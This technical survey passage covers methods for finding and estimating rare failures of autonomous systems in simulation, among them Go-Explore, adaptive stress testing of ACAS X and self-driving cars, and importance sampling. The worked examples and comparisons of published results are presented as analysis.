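Multiple shooting requires access to the simulator's state and the ability to start runs from any chosen state. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses Go-Explore, which requires neither. Go-Explore's developers built it to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete a long series of steps before receiving any points. A tester who knows only whether a run failed similarly gets no feedback on progress towards a failure.

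Go-Explore keeps a pool of *cells*, each storing one way of reaching a particular situation. It picks a cell, returns to it, continues with random disturbances, and adds any new cells it reaches. If it finds a better route to a known cell, it replaces the stored route. It favours cells that have led to good results and cells it has rarely visited.

In the original version, a cell groups similar game states. Koren and Kochenderfer treated the simulator as a black box, so they identified a cell by the step number and a rounded version of the last disturbance. To return to a cell, the program replays the recorded disturbances. This works without access to the simulator's state, but it can put different situations in the same cell. If two runs have similar disturbances at the same step, the program keeps only one of them, even if the pedestrian is at the kerb in one and in the road in the other.

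Koren and Kochenderfer then improved the failures with the *backward algorithm*, which trains a neural network to choose disturbances. Training starts at the last step of a known failure, where the network has only one disturbance left to choose. The starting point then moves back one step at a time until the network chooses every disturbance in the run, so each stage adds only a little to what it has already learned. The standard version moves back only once the network does at least as well as the known failure. Koren and Kochenderfer instead allowed a fixed amount of training at each step, so they knew the total amount in advance.

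They used the crosswalk test in three versions. In the easy one, the pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the lane, an average walk leads to a collision, and the score rewards runs that end with the pedestrian close to the car. In the medium one, the pedestrian starts six metres away, a collision requires unusual behaviour, and the score contains no distance. Both have 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The hard version is the same as the medium one but with 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. They compared Go-Explore with two learning methods, deep reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search:

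| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning | Most likely failure of the three | No failure | No failure |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Failure | More likely failure than Go-Explore's | No failure |
| Go-Explore | Least likely failure of the three | Failure | Failure |

The medium and hard versions both cover five seconds and differ only in the number of decisions. Doubling that number from 50 to 100 was enough to stop Monte Carlo tree search from finding a failure within the 100 iterations allowed for each method. Shorter steps also make independent random accelerations cancel out more, so random exploration has a harder time pushing the pedestrian off course.

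The backward algorithm made every failure more likely. In the easy version, it brought the failures from both learning methods close to the best possible score. These improvements took much more computation, because the algorithm used batches ten times as large as those of the original searches. It still makes sense to use Go-Explore to find a first failure and deep reinforcement learning to refine it, since each method is good at its own task and poor at the other's.

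The known failure can also come from a different simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes searching for failures in a fast, simplified simulator, then using them as starting points for the backward algorithm in a slow, detailed one. Some of these failures may exist only because the fast simulator is inaccurate. Others also occur in the detailed simulator once the sequence is adjusted, and the algorithm can find those adjustments with far fewer detailed simulations than a search from scratch.

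### When the layout of the environment is unknown

All these methods vary what happens during a run. A tester may also want to know which arrangement of obstacles would make a car crash, but the arrangement is fixed before the run starts, so there is no sequence of disturbances to extend. Elimelech and colleagues adapted tree search to this problem in a paper published in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in May 2026, and called the result *meta-planning*.

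Each point in the tree is a complete simulation: a layout, the car's trajectory through it, and everything the car's sensors observed. To extend the tree, the program picks a simulation, moves or replaces some of the obstacles, and works out what the car does in the new layout. A layout can hold any number of objects, so it can describe open environments better than a fixed list of numbers can. Because every point contains a finished run, the method can also test whether the car reaches its goal, which is hard to do in a search over unfinished runs.

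Changing an obstacle doesn't affect the car until its sensors pick up the change. The program therefore finds the first moment in the old trajectory when the car would have observed something different, returns the simulator to that moment, and simulates only the rest. Finding this moment takes less computation than simulating, since it requires neither the car's physics nor its neural network. If the tester knows the sensor's range and angle, the program can find it with simple geometry.

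When choosing which simulation to extend, the program usually takes the one in which the car came closest to a collision. One time in five, it explores instead. It generates a random layout and extends the simulation most similar to it, where

distance = w · (difference in layout) + (1 − w) · (difference in trajectory)

and w is between 0 and 1. The second term matters because very different layouts can lead to the same drive. A simplified version compares only the layouts, which means that it doesn't have to simulate the random one.

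In the experiment, a car steered by a neural network had to follow a winding track without touching its edges or any of three round obstacles. The network received a laser scan of the track as an image of 100 by 50 pixels, and had learned to drive by trial and error on many random tracks. The search could place the obstacles anywhere on the track. Elimelech and colleagues used three track lengths and made 20 attempts with each method. These are the averages for the shortest and the longest track, where a step is one decision by the car's network:

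| Method | Short track: layouts | Short track: steps | Long track: layouts | Long track: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Random tree, obstacles replaced anywhere | 117 | 3,731 | 195 | 14,547 |
| Random tree, obstacles shifted | 112 | 3,354 | 197 | 12,673 |
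| Tree that always extends the closest call | 78 | 2,509 | 143 | 10,372 |
| RRT comparing layouts only | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |
| RRT comparing layouts and trajectories | 72 | 2,397 | 120 | 8,250 |

On the long track, the simplified RRT needed about a third as many steps as random testing, mostly because it tested fewer layouts. Random testing used about 91 steps per layout and the simplified RRT about 68, so partial simulation alone reduced the steps per layout by about a quarter. The full RRT used 6,371 steps to extend its tree, fewer than the simplified RRT, but the steps needed to simulate the random layouts offset the difference.

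The advantage over random layouts grew with the length of the track, which is encouraging. But even on the long track, a random layout caused a crash about once in 240 attempts, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work with a failure rate of one in a million. The competing methods were also handicapped. The genetic algorithm had a population of only four layouts. Bayesian optimisation ran with default settings and treated the obstacles as numbered, so it counted swapping two identical obstacles as a new layout. Elimelech and colleagues claim only that meta-planning deserves a place among the available methods.

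### Exact replay and uncontrolled randomness

Every method in this section depends on returning to an earlier state, except those that simulate every run in full. Bak and colleagues used a simulator that can save and reload its state, while Koren and Kochenderfer replayed the disturbances. Multiple shooting is more demanding because it starts the simulator in states that no run has reached. A tester can hardly do that with a program like ACAS X, whose internal state is hidden. Meta-planning requires returning to an earlier state and continuing in an altered environment.

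A replay has to be exact. Suppose each step of a simulation has a 1% chance of turning out differently when repeated. An 80-step replay then reproduces the original run with probability 0.99^80, or about 45%. Otherwise, the search continues from a different state than the intended one, and any score or distance stored for the intended state may be wrong for the state actually reached. Corso and colleagues count difficulty with randomness among the main weaknesses of tree methods.

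The best solution is to control the randomness, by fixing the seeds or by treating every random draw as a disturbance. A saved state must then include the random number generator's state. If some randomness remains, such as the timing of parallel programs, loading a saved state still works better than replay, because the search at least starts from the right state. But the failing sequence it finds may not fail again, so the tester should run it many times and report how often it fails.

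Randomness is less of a problem for methods that do not rely on repeating a particular run. Go-Explore originally used exact replay to find a solution, then used the backward algorithm to train a program that could also cope with random deviations. Multilevel splitting, a way of estimating failure probabilities, relies on randomness to make restarts from the same state turn out differently.

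## Training an adversary to find the most likely failure

Almost any system fails if the environment can do anything, and a tree search succeeds when it reaches any failure, however far-fetched. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft collision avoidance, instead looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability under the disturbance model. It trains a program, the *adversary*, to choose the disturbances.

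In the lost-readings example, simple arithmetic gives the answer. Every extra loss makes a sequence nine times less likely, so the most likely failure has no more losses than it needs. It loses exactly five readings in a row and receives the other 15, with probability

0.1^5 · 0.9^15 ≈ 2.1 × 10^-6

The losses can begin at any of readings 1 to 16, so 16 sequences tie as the most likely failure. The total probability of failure is 145 in a million. Each of these sequences accounts for about one seventieth of that, and all 16 together account for only 23%. In the other 77% of failures, the system loses at least one more reading. The most likely failure is therefore simpler than a typical one, which makes it easy to learn from, but its probability is a poor estimate of how often the system fails.

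The answer also depends on when the simulation stops. If the example stopped at the fifth loss in a row instead of drawing all 20 readings, the probability would be 10 in a million for losing readings 1 to 5 and still 2.1 in a million for losing readings 16 to 20. The tie would disappear, and the search would favor the earliest failure. Most of the simulators below stop at a failure.

### The adversary's reward

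Lee and colleagues set up the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a learner that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step, the learner sees a state, picks an action, moves to the next state and receives a number called the reward. It tries to maximize the total reward. Here the learner is the adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the simulator that responds to them.

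The reward has three parts:

- If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a bonus R(E).
- If the run ends without one, it receives −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run stayed from failure.
- At every other step, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance x in state s.

The total for a run is therefore

G = Σ log p(x(t) | s(t)) + R(E) after a failure

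G = Σ log p(x(t) | s(t)) − d otherwise

The reward uses logarithms because a learner adds up its rewards, while the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the first term equals log p(x) for the whole sequence. Every failure earns the same bonus, and a higher probability has a higher logarithm, so the failure with the largest total is the most likely one.

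### When likely moves lead away from failure

The likelihood term works against the other two. Each step towards a failure usually requires an improbable disturbance, and the adversary pays for it. In the lost-readings example, losing a reading instead of receiving it lowers the total by ln 9, or about 2.2. Let the miss distance be the number of further losses that the longest streak would need to reach five. The table gives the total reward for runs whose only losses form a single streak:

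| Losses in a row | No bonus | Bonus of 100 | No bonus, miss distance × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | −7.1 | −52.1 |
| 1 | −8.3 | −8.3 | −44.3 |
| 2 | −9.5 | −9.5 | −36.5 |
| 3 | −10.7 | −10.7 | −28.7 |
| 4 | −11.9 | −11.9 | −20.9 |
| 5 (failure) | −13.1 | 86.9 | −13.1 |

Without a bonus, the adversary does best by leaving the sensor alone. Any bonus above 6 makes a failure the best outcome. But even with a bonus of 100, the total falls with each of the first four losses, so an adversary that learns by small improvements moves away from the failure until it finds one by luck. Giving the miss distance more weight fixes this, because each loss then adds 10 to the total and subtracts only 2.2.

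A tester doesn't know in advance how improbable the most likely failure is, so it makes sense to set the penalty for a run without a failure far above the total penalty for disturbances. In the crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues set the penalty for a run without a collision at 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. In the collisions they found, the penalties for disturbances totalled between 1.7 and 161.

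Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, had to strike the same balance. They tested software that predicts an airliner's path from a list of waypoints, and scaled the miss distance by 100 so that the likelihood would not dominate it. They also let d go below zero for failures, further for severe ones, and multiplied the reward for a failure by 100:

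(log p − d) · 100

The formula works only when its bracketed term is positive. A mild failure with d = −20 and log p = −100 scores −8,000, far below a near miss with d = 20, which scores −120. Severe failures turned out to be plentiful in the software Moss and his co-authors tested, so the search could find them. For a system that fails rarely and only slightly, the formula would drive the adversary away from the failures. Moss and his co-authors warn that it may not suit other problems.

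### Monte Carlo tree search

To train the adversary, Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of disturbance sequences, one run at a time. For every disturbance x tried in a situation s, it stores the number of tries N(s, x) and the average reward Q(s, x) collected from that point to the end of the run. N(s) is the total number of visits to s. Each run has four stages:

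1. Follow the tree from the start, choosing in each situation the disturbance with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).
2. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with random disturbances, which is called a *rollout*.
4. Update the averages for every choice made along the tree.

The square root adds most to the scores of disturbances that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that in 100 visits, one disturbance has averaged −20 over 50 tries and another −30 over 5 tries. With c = 10, their scores are −17 and −20, so the search repeats the first. With c = 100, the value that Lee and his co-authors used, the scores are 10 and 66, so the search tries the second again.

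Continuous disturbances cause a difficulty here. There is always another one to try, so a search could pick a new one at every visit and never find out which of the old ones were any good. *Progressive widening* allows a new disturbance only while the number already tried in that situation is below

k · N(s)^α

Lee and his co-authors set k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 disturbances after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000. Their two-aircraft searches lasted 2,000 runs, or about six for each opening disturbance, so most of the later disturbances came from rollouts. The program therefore also records the best complete run, which the tree alone would not preserve.

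Moss and colleagues ran each method 5,000 times on the flight-path software. Tree search produced 4,394 failures, random sampling produced 5, and the cross-entropy method, which tunes the sampling probabilities towards failure, produced 24. Runs drawn from a database of existing air routes produced none. Tree search and random sampling differed much less in how soon they found a first failure, which happened on run 61 and run 128 respectively. Most of tree search's advantage came afterwards, when it returned to failures it had already found and varied them. Many of the failures involve two nearly identical waypoints in a row, and some differ from one another only slightly, so the software may have only a small number of separate faults.

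### Choosing seeds instead of disturbances

Because ACAS X does not expose its internal state, Lee and colleagues could not build a tree of states. Instead, they used random seeds as the adversary's actions. At each step, the adversary gives the simulator a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from p(x | s). The simulator returns only the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

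The adversary identifies a situation by the list of seeds that led to it, and returns to it by replaying those seeds from the start. It never receives the state or even the disturbance. This makes the method easy to apply to large simulators with many parts, since nobody has to collect or restore the state of every part.

Picking seeds at random draws disturbances from the disturbance model, so every rollout is an ordinary random simulation, but the adversary can choose only among disturbances that the model happens to produce. If a failure needs a gust with a one in 10,000 chance at a particular step, the search has to try about 10,000 new seeds at that step to find it. A seed also fixes everything that happens in a step, so when Koren and colleagues put two pedestrians on the crosswalk, tree search could not keep one pedestrian's movement while improving the other's. It ended up with a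 needlessly improbable path for the pedestrian who was not hit.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, every aircraft carried the same prototype of ACAS X. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory perfectly, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The adversary controlled only how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The probabilities came from a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of US air traffic.

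The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft that started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre. In the other encounters, Lee and his co-authors could not tell whether the search had missed a near-collision or whether none was possible from that starting position. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, they ran tree search and random sampling for equal times on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, and random sampling found none at any of the time limits.

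Several of the two-aircraft cases depended on the pilot's delay. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb, which is the right advice at that moment, but the two aircraft pass through the same altitude before the pilot reacts. The pilot's aircraft is now below the other one and climbs towards it. Most cases also needed other things to go wrong, such as the aircraft turning towards each other.

The three-aircraft encounters exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages to decide which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In the cases that the adversary found, all three received contradictory messages. ACAS X then gave them all the same climb rate, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew that pairwise coordination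 could cause this, and Lee and his co-authors report that both the ACAS X team and its predecessor's team were working on the problem.

Other cases were less useful. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as the two were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against this by alerting earlier, but pilots would then get many more unnecessary alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often pilots fly this way. Lee and his co-authors think it happens even less often than their model predicts, because the model leaves out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive.

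### Comparing two systems

ACAS X was to replace TCAS, the system already in service, so its developers also needed to know where it did worse than TCAS. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one for each system. The adversary earned the bonus when ACAS X failed and lost the same amount when TCAS failed. A smaller miss distance under ACAS X or a larger one under TCAS also raised its reward, and the total included the log-likelihoods of both runs.

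The search covered 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each, or 27,000 in all. ACAS X had near-collisions in 28 of these runs, which came from 10 starting positions. With the roles of the two systems reversed, TCAS had near-collisions in 39 runs, which came from 22. Runs from the same starting position are likely to resemble one another, so the number of starting positions is probably the better comparison. It favours ACAS X more strongly than the number of runs does, though 10 and 22 are both small numbers.

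Neither count measures risk, because the adversary searched for failures instead of sampling encounters at their natural frequency. Lincoln Laboratory measured risk in tests on nearly six million simulated encounters and put the probability of a near mid-air collision at 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X.

The paired runs are more useful for explaining the differences. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary advisories but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed its advice, but because of the pilots' delay, the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by advising slightly earlier and without reversing its advice. The comparison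 isn't perfectly controlled, because the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour once the aircraft behave differently in the two simulators.

### Replacing the tree with a neural network

Tree search treats every list of seeds as a separate situation, so finding that a pedestrian should step out when the car is 15 metres away doesn't help in another branch where the car is 16 metres away. Koren and colleagues used *deep reinforcement learning*, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network takes in the positions and speeds of the pedestrians relative to the car and outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to higher rewards more likely.

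They compared it with tree search on three versions of the crosswalk test. A reward closer to zero means a more probable collision:

| Version | Simulator steps per tree search | Simulator steps, network | Reward, tree search | Same without sensor noise | Reward, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from mid-lane | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres from mid-lane | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
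| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Koren and his co-authors write that the network needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. They got this figure by multiplying the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. Even with that multiplication, the claim does not hold for the second version, where the network needed 43%. In single searches, which the table reports, tree search reached a collision in that version with far fewer steps than the network, because an ordinary walk across the road already leads to one. The network's advantage is clearer in the harder versions and in the quality of the collisions.

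The collisions found this way are "most likely" only in a loose sense, because the rewards don't contain the actual log-likelihood. The penalty at each step is log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average one, in standard deviations. For a bell curve, the true penalty is M²/2. Ten disturbances with M = 1 get a total penalty of 6.9 under the first formula, and a single one with M = 10 gets 2.4. The true penalties are 5 and 50. Training therefore favors one violent movement over ten mild ones, although the mild ones are far more probable. It also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a disturbance at step 100 gets only 37% of the penalty it would get at the start.

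Part of the network's lead comes from sensor noise. The most probable value of each error is zero, and the network learned to keep the errors near zero, which tree search could not do because it draws them at random. Without the noise, the gap between the two in the first version shrinks from 69 to 9.

A network trained this way still needs access to the simulator's state and handles only one starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed both limitations in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. They used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of what it has done, and gave it only the previous disturbance and the starting conditions as input. They varied the car's starting distance and speed and the pedestrian's starting position and speed, which together make five numbers, and divided each number's range in two, giving 32 combinations.

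A single network trained on the whole range found collisions in all 32 regions when it could try many starting points in each. Tree search, run separately at the centre of each region, found collisions in 21. From the same 32 centre points, the single network found 25 collisions, and networks trained separately for each point found 29 or 30. The single network therefore found fewer failures from these points than the separate networks, but it needed one training run instead of 32. The most probable collision it found did not start from a centre point, so testing only those points would have missed it.

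All these adversaries rely on a miss distance to guide them. Without one, Go-Explore can be a better way to find the first failure.

### Crashes that the system could not have avoided

In two of the three versions above, the pedestrian is to blame for the collision. The disturbance model allows this because it scores movements only by their probability.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports 25 failures that a tree search found in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian caused the failure by moving too close to a car that had already stopped well before the crosswalk.

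Their remedy is to write responsibility into the reward. They used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance and say how a driver must respond when it is breached. For a car that reacts at once and approaches someone who is not moving along the road, the safe distance is the stopping distance:

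d = v² / (2 · b)

Here v is the car's speed and b is the braking that the rules require. At 11.2 metres per second and the 0.7 g of braking used in the experiment, d is 9.1 metres. The rules set a similar limit for sideways distance. When both distances are too short, the car must make the prescribed response, and every time step in which it doesn't counts as improper.

A collision then counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a limit that the tester sets. The same share replaces the distance to the pedestrian in the penalty for other runs, so that bad driving guides the search. (The published formula subtracts the share, which would reward good driving. The explanation around it implies the opposite sign.)

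Corso and colleagues trained a network with each reward on a scene with one pedestrian and drew 1,000 sequences from each network. With the ordinary reward, the car had done nothing wrong in most of the collisions. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, a fault that an engineer can fix.

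Under the rules, a crash can be avoidable without being the car's fault. In one of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, the car slows down as a pedestrian approaches, and the pedestrian walks into its side. A careful human driver might have stopped, but the car did nothing improper under the rules, so an adversary trained with the new reward isn't rewarded for finding such cases. The results also depend on settings such as the response time, which Corso and his co-authors assumed to be zero. That suits their simulated car but would be unfair to a real one.

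### Letting people mark the dangerous moments

Some tests have no usable disturbance model. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a car on a simulated three-lane motorway. The adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing, giving 5^8 = 390,625 combinations per step. The probabilities of these combinations were unknown, each driver's actions depend on the others', and a made-up likelihood term could easily favour the wrong behaviour.

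They dropped the term and asked people to label moments from simulated drives as dangerous or safe. A neural network learned from the labels to give any situation a danger score μ, along with a variance σ² that shows how unsure it is. The reward at each step is

(1 − σ²) · β · μ + σ² · h

where h is a simple measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead and β brings the two parts to a similar size. Where the network is confident, the human judgement counts. Where it isn't, the simple measure takes over.

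Du and Driggs-Campbell first tried to find critical moments by checking when the car's own software rated its best action far above the average one. This hardly helped, because a car surrounded by others at safe distances is in no danger but still has one clearly best action, which is to stay put. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions look equally bad, so the measure does not flag the moment as critical.

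With the human labels, the failures contained more dangerous driving. In one of two traffic situations, the median share of steps that broke the responsibility rules rose from 21% to 32%. The failures became more instructive because the car misbehaved for longer before the crash, but these figures don't measure how often the search found failures. Without the likelihood term, the adversary no longer looks for the most likely failure, so someone still has to judge whether the traffic in each failure is believable.

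### One adversary for many encounters at sea

More recently, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ship traffic in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested a simple collision-avoidance system whose known weakness is that it responds to only one other ship at a time. The adversary steered two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints on its way to a fixed destination. It could turn a ship by at most 30 degrees at each waypoint, which kept the ships moving forward and made their courses more believable than continuous steering would.

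After training on 100 ship traffic situations, an adversary using a recurrent network caused collisions in 68 of them. It averaged 66.8 over five training runs, compared with 65.2 for a network without memory and 51.8 for another learning method, soft actor-critic. Memory therefore made little difference to the average, though it made the results vary less between training runs. In some of the remaining situations, the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the tested ship.

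Sitorus and colleagues didn't report how many collisions random waypoints would have caused, so it is hard to say how much the training contributed. They also had no model of how real ships behave. The likelihood term in their reward only penalizes sharp changes of course, and another term rewards the adversary for steering towards an interception. The adversary finds collisions with fairly smooth courses, but how probable those collisions are in real traffic is unknown.

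In their most instructive test, they made a small change to the system, having it avoid other ships by turning left instead of right, and the trained adversary's collisions fell from 68 to 19. After more training against both versions, the adversary caused 55 collisions with each. A company that tested each new release with its old adversary could mistake such a drop for an improvement in safety, when much of it occurred only because the adversary had learned to exploit the previous version.

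## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

In the lost-readings example, the most likely failure has a probability of about 2 in a million, but the system fails 145 times in a million runs overall. Plain random testing takes about 690,000 runs to measure this overall rate to within 10%. Testers can avoid most of these runs by making failures more frequent in a way whose effect they can calculate, then correcting the result for that effect.

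### Correcting for a biased sample

*Importance sampling* draws the disturbance sequences from a proposal distribution q(x) instead of the disturbance model p(x). Each failure then counts by its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the proposal produces a particular failure ten times as often as real operation does, each occurrence counts as a tenth. With N runs, the estimate is

P(fail) ≈ (1/N) · Σ w(x) · 1[f(x) violates the requirement]

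This is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true failure probability. The average contribution of one run is

Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[failure] = Σ p(x) · 1[failure] = P(fail)

The proposal cancels out as long as it can produce every failure that p(x) can. If it never draws some failing sequence, the estimate leaves that sequence out, and the results don't show that it is missing.

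Being right on average is little use if single estimates vary wildly. The relative variance per run is

(Σ p(x)²/q(x) over all failing x) / P(fail)² − 1

Dividing this by N and taking the square root gives the typical relative error. For plain sampling, where q equals p, the formula gives about 6,900 in the example.

The best possible proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities:

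q*(x) = p(x) · 1[f(x) violates the requirement] / P(fail)

Every weight then equals P(fail), the variance is zero, and a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains P(fail), so a tester would already need the answer to use it, and practical methods instead approximate q* from simulations.

The ideal proposal distribution changes if the simulator has randomness the tester can't control, so that a sequence x fails only with some probability P(x). Corso and colleagues give it as proportional to p(x) · √P(x). A sequence that fails one time in a hundred is then sampled a tenth as often as an equally likely one that always fails, instead of a hundredth as often.

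### How weights degrade over a long test

An obvious proposal for the lost-readings example is to raise the loss rate from 0.1 to 0.5. A quarter of all runs then fail. A run with k losses has the weight

w(x) = (0.1/0.5)^k · (0.9/0.5)^(20−k) = 0.2^k · 1.8^(20−k)

The proposal produces 1,700 times as many failures, but the relative variance per run falls only from about 6,900 to about 4,020, which reduces the number of runs needed by about 42%. Most of these failures add little to the estimate because they contain too many losses. A typical run at this loss rate loses ten readings and has a weight of 0.00004, while a failure with only five losses has a weight of 2.2, or 59,000 times as much. The 16 sequences with exactly five losses, all in a row, account for 23% of the failure probability, but the proposal draws one of them only once in 65,536 runs on average.

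With 40 readings instead of 20, the same proposal is a disaster. Nearly half the runs fail, yet the relative variance rises to about 36 million, against about 3,100 for plain sampling. Each extra reading multiplies the sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all sequences by

0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 = 1.64

whether or not that reading has anything to do with a failure. Twenty extra readings multiply it by about 20,000.

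The estimate from a thousand runs would usually be far too low, and a tester might not notice. The runs would produce about 470 failures, nearly all with tiny weights. The spread of the weights would also look small, because the rare runs with large weights would be missing from the sample.

### The cross-entropy method

The loss rate of 0.5 was a guess. The *cross-entropy method* tunes the proposal by simulation. The tester picks a family of distributions q(x; θ), such as all constant loss rates θ, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, each round works like this:

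1. Draw a batch of sequences from the current proposal, which starts close to p(x), and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by robustness and keep the worst 1% to 20%. Once failures make up at least that share, keep exactly the failures.
3. Give each run it keeps the weight p(x)/q(x; θ).
4. Choose the new θ that maximises the weighted sum of log q(x; θ) over these runs, and start again.

The ranking in the second step lets the method start even if the first batches contain no failures. For many common distributions, the fourth step only requires taking an average. In the example, the new loss rate is the weighted average of the share of readings lost in each kept run.

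A failing run in the example loses 6.4 of its 20 readings on average, so the method settles at a loss rate of about 0.32. The relative variance is then about 450, a fifteenth of that of plain sampling. With 40 readings, the method settles at 0.21, because failing runs are mostly ordinary apart from the streak that causes the failure. The variance is then about 940, a third of that of plain sampling. Tuning keeps the variance below that of plain sampling in both cases, but the advantage is smaller for the longer run because a constant loss rate has to raise losses throughout the run to produce one bad stretch.

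### Letting the proposal depend on the state

The remedy is to raise the loss rate only when it helps. Let v(s) again be the probability of failure from state s, including the time remaining, and let s′ be the state that disturbance x leads to. The ideal proposal for a single step is

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

This proposal makes each disturbance more likely to the extent that the disturbance increases the danger. At the start of the lost-readings test, it loses the first reading with probability 0.16 instead of 0.1. The increase is small because a fatal streak can still begin later. The probability of losing the next reading rises to 0.49 after one loss, 0.90 after two in a row, 0.99 after three and 0.999 after four. If only five readings remain and the previous one arrived, the proposal loses all five with certainty.

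The weight of a whole run is the product of p(x | s)/q(x | s) over its steps, and in this product nearly everything cancels:

w = [v(s(1))/v(s(2))] · [v(s(2))/v(s(3))] · … · [v(s(T))/v(s(T+1))] = v(s(1))/v(s(T+1))

Every run ends in failure, where v is 1, so every weight equals v(s(1)), the failure probability. The variance is therefore zero, however long the test is.

This is the ideal proposal applied one step at a time, and it requires the same unknown answer. But a rough v is much easier to use than a rough guess at whole sequences. In a harmless state, where no single disturbance changes the danger much, q stays close to p and the step multiplies the weight by almost one. The left-turn test with five vehicles used this kind of proposal, with a rough v built from pairs of vehicles.

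### Learning the proposal from simulations

Calculating v state by state is practical only for small problems. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained neural networks to approximate the proposal directly. The networks take the current state and return the centre and spread of a bell curve, from which the program draws the next disturbance.

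The training data should be failing runs in their natural proportions, but these are exactly what the tester lacks. The program that Delecki and colleagues wrote therefore keeps a set of runs that it gradually replaces with better examples. In each round, it draws a new run x′ for every old run x and makes the replacement with probability

min(1, w(x′)/w(x))

The weights here include a smooth score instead of a pass/fail verdict, so near misses also get some weight. With a pass/fail verdict, the set would rarely move towards failure at first. The program then adjusts the networks to make the disturbances in the current set more likely. It also includes every training run in the estimate, so training doesn't need separate runs.

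They compared this with plain sampling, with a cross-entropy method that ignores the state, and with the method of *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), which extends the cross-entropy method to sequences of decisions. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The last four columns give the average error as a percentage of the true failure probability:

| Task | Steps | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | 2022 method | Delecki and colleagues |
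|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum pushed by random forces | 20 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10^-5 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 × 10^-5 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The F-16 result is the most impressive, because that test has 200 steps with six disturbances each. The learned proposal adds most of its error to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft starts to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre. The advantage is smaller in the aircraft collision task, where it falls short of the factor of two that Delecki and colleagues claim over every other method. The "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 200 failures, which leaves an uncertainty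 of about 7%, too much to determine whether the new method's error is 6% or less.

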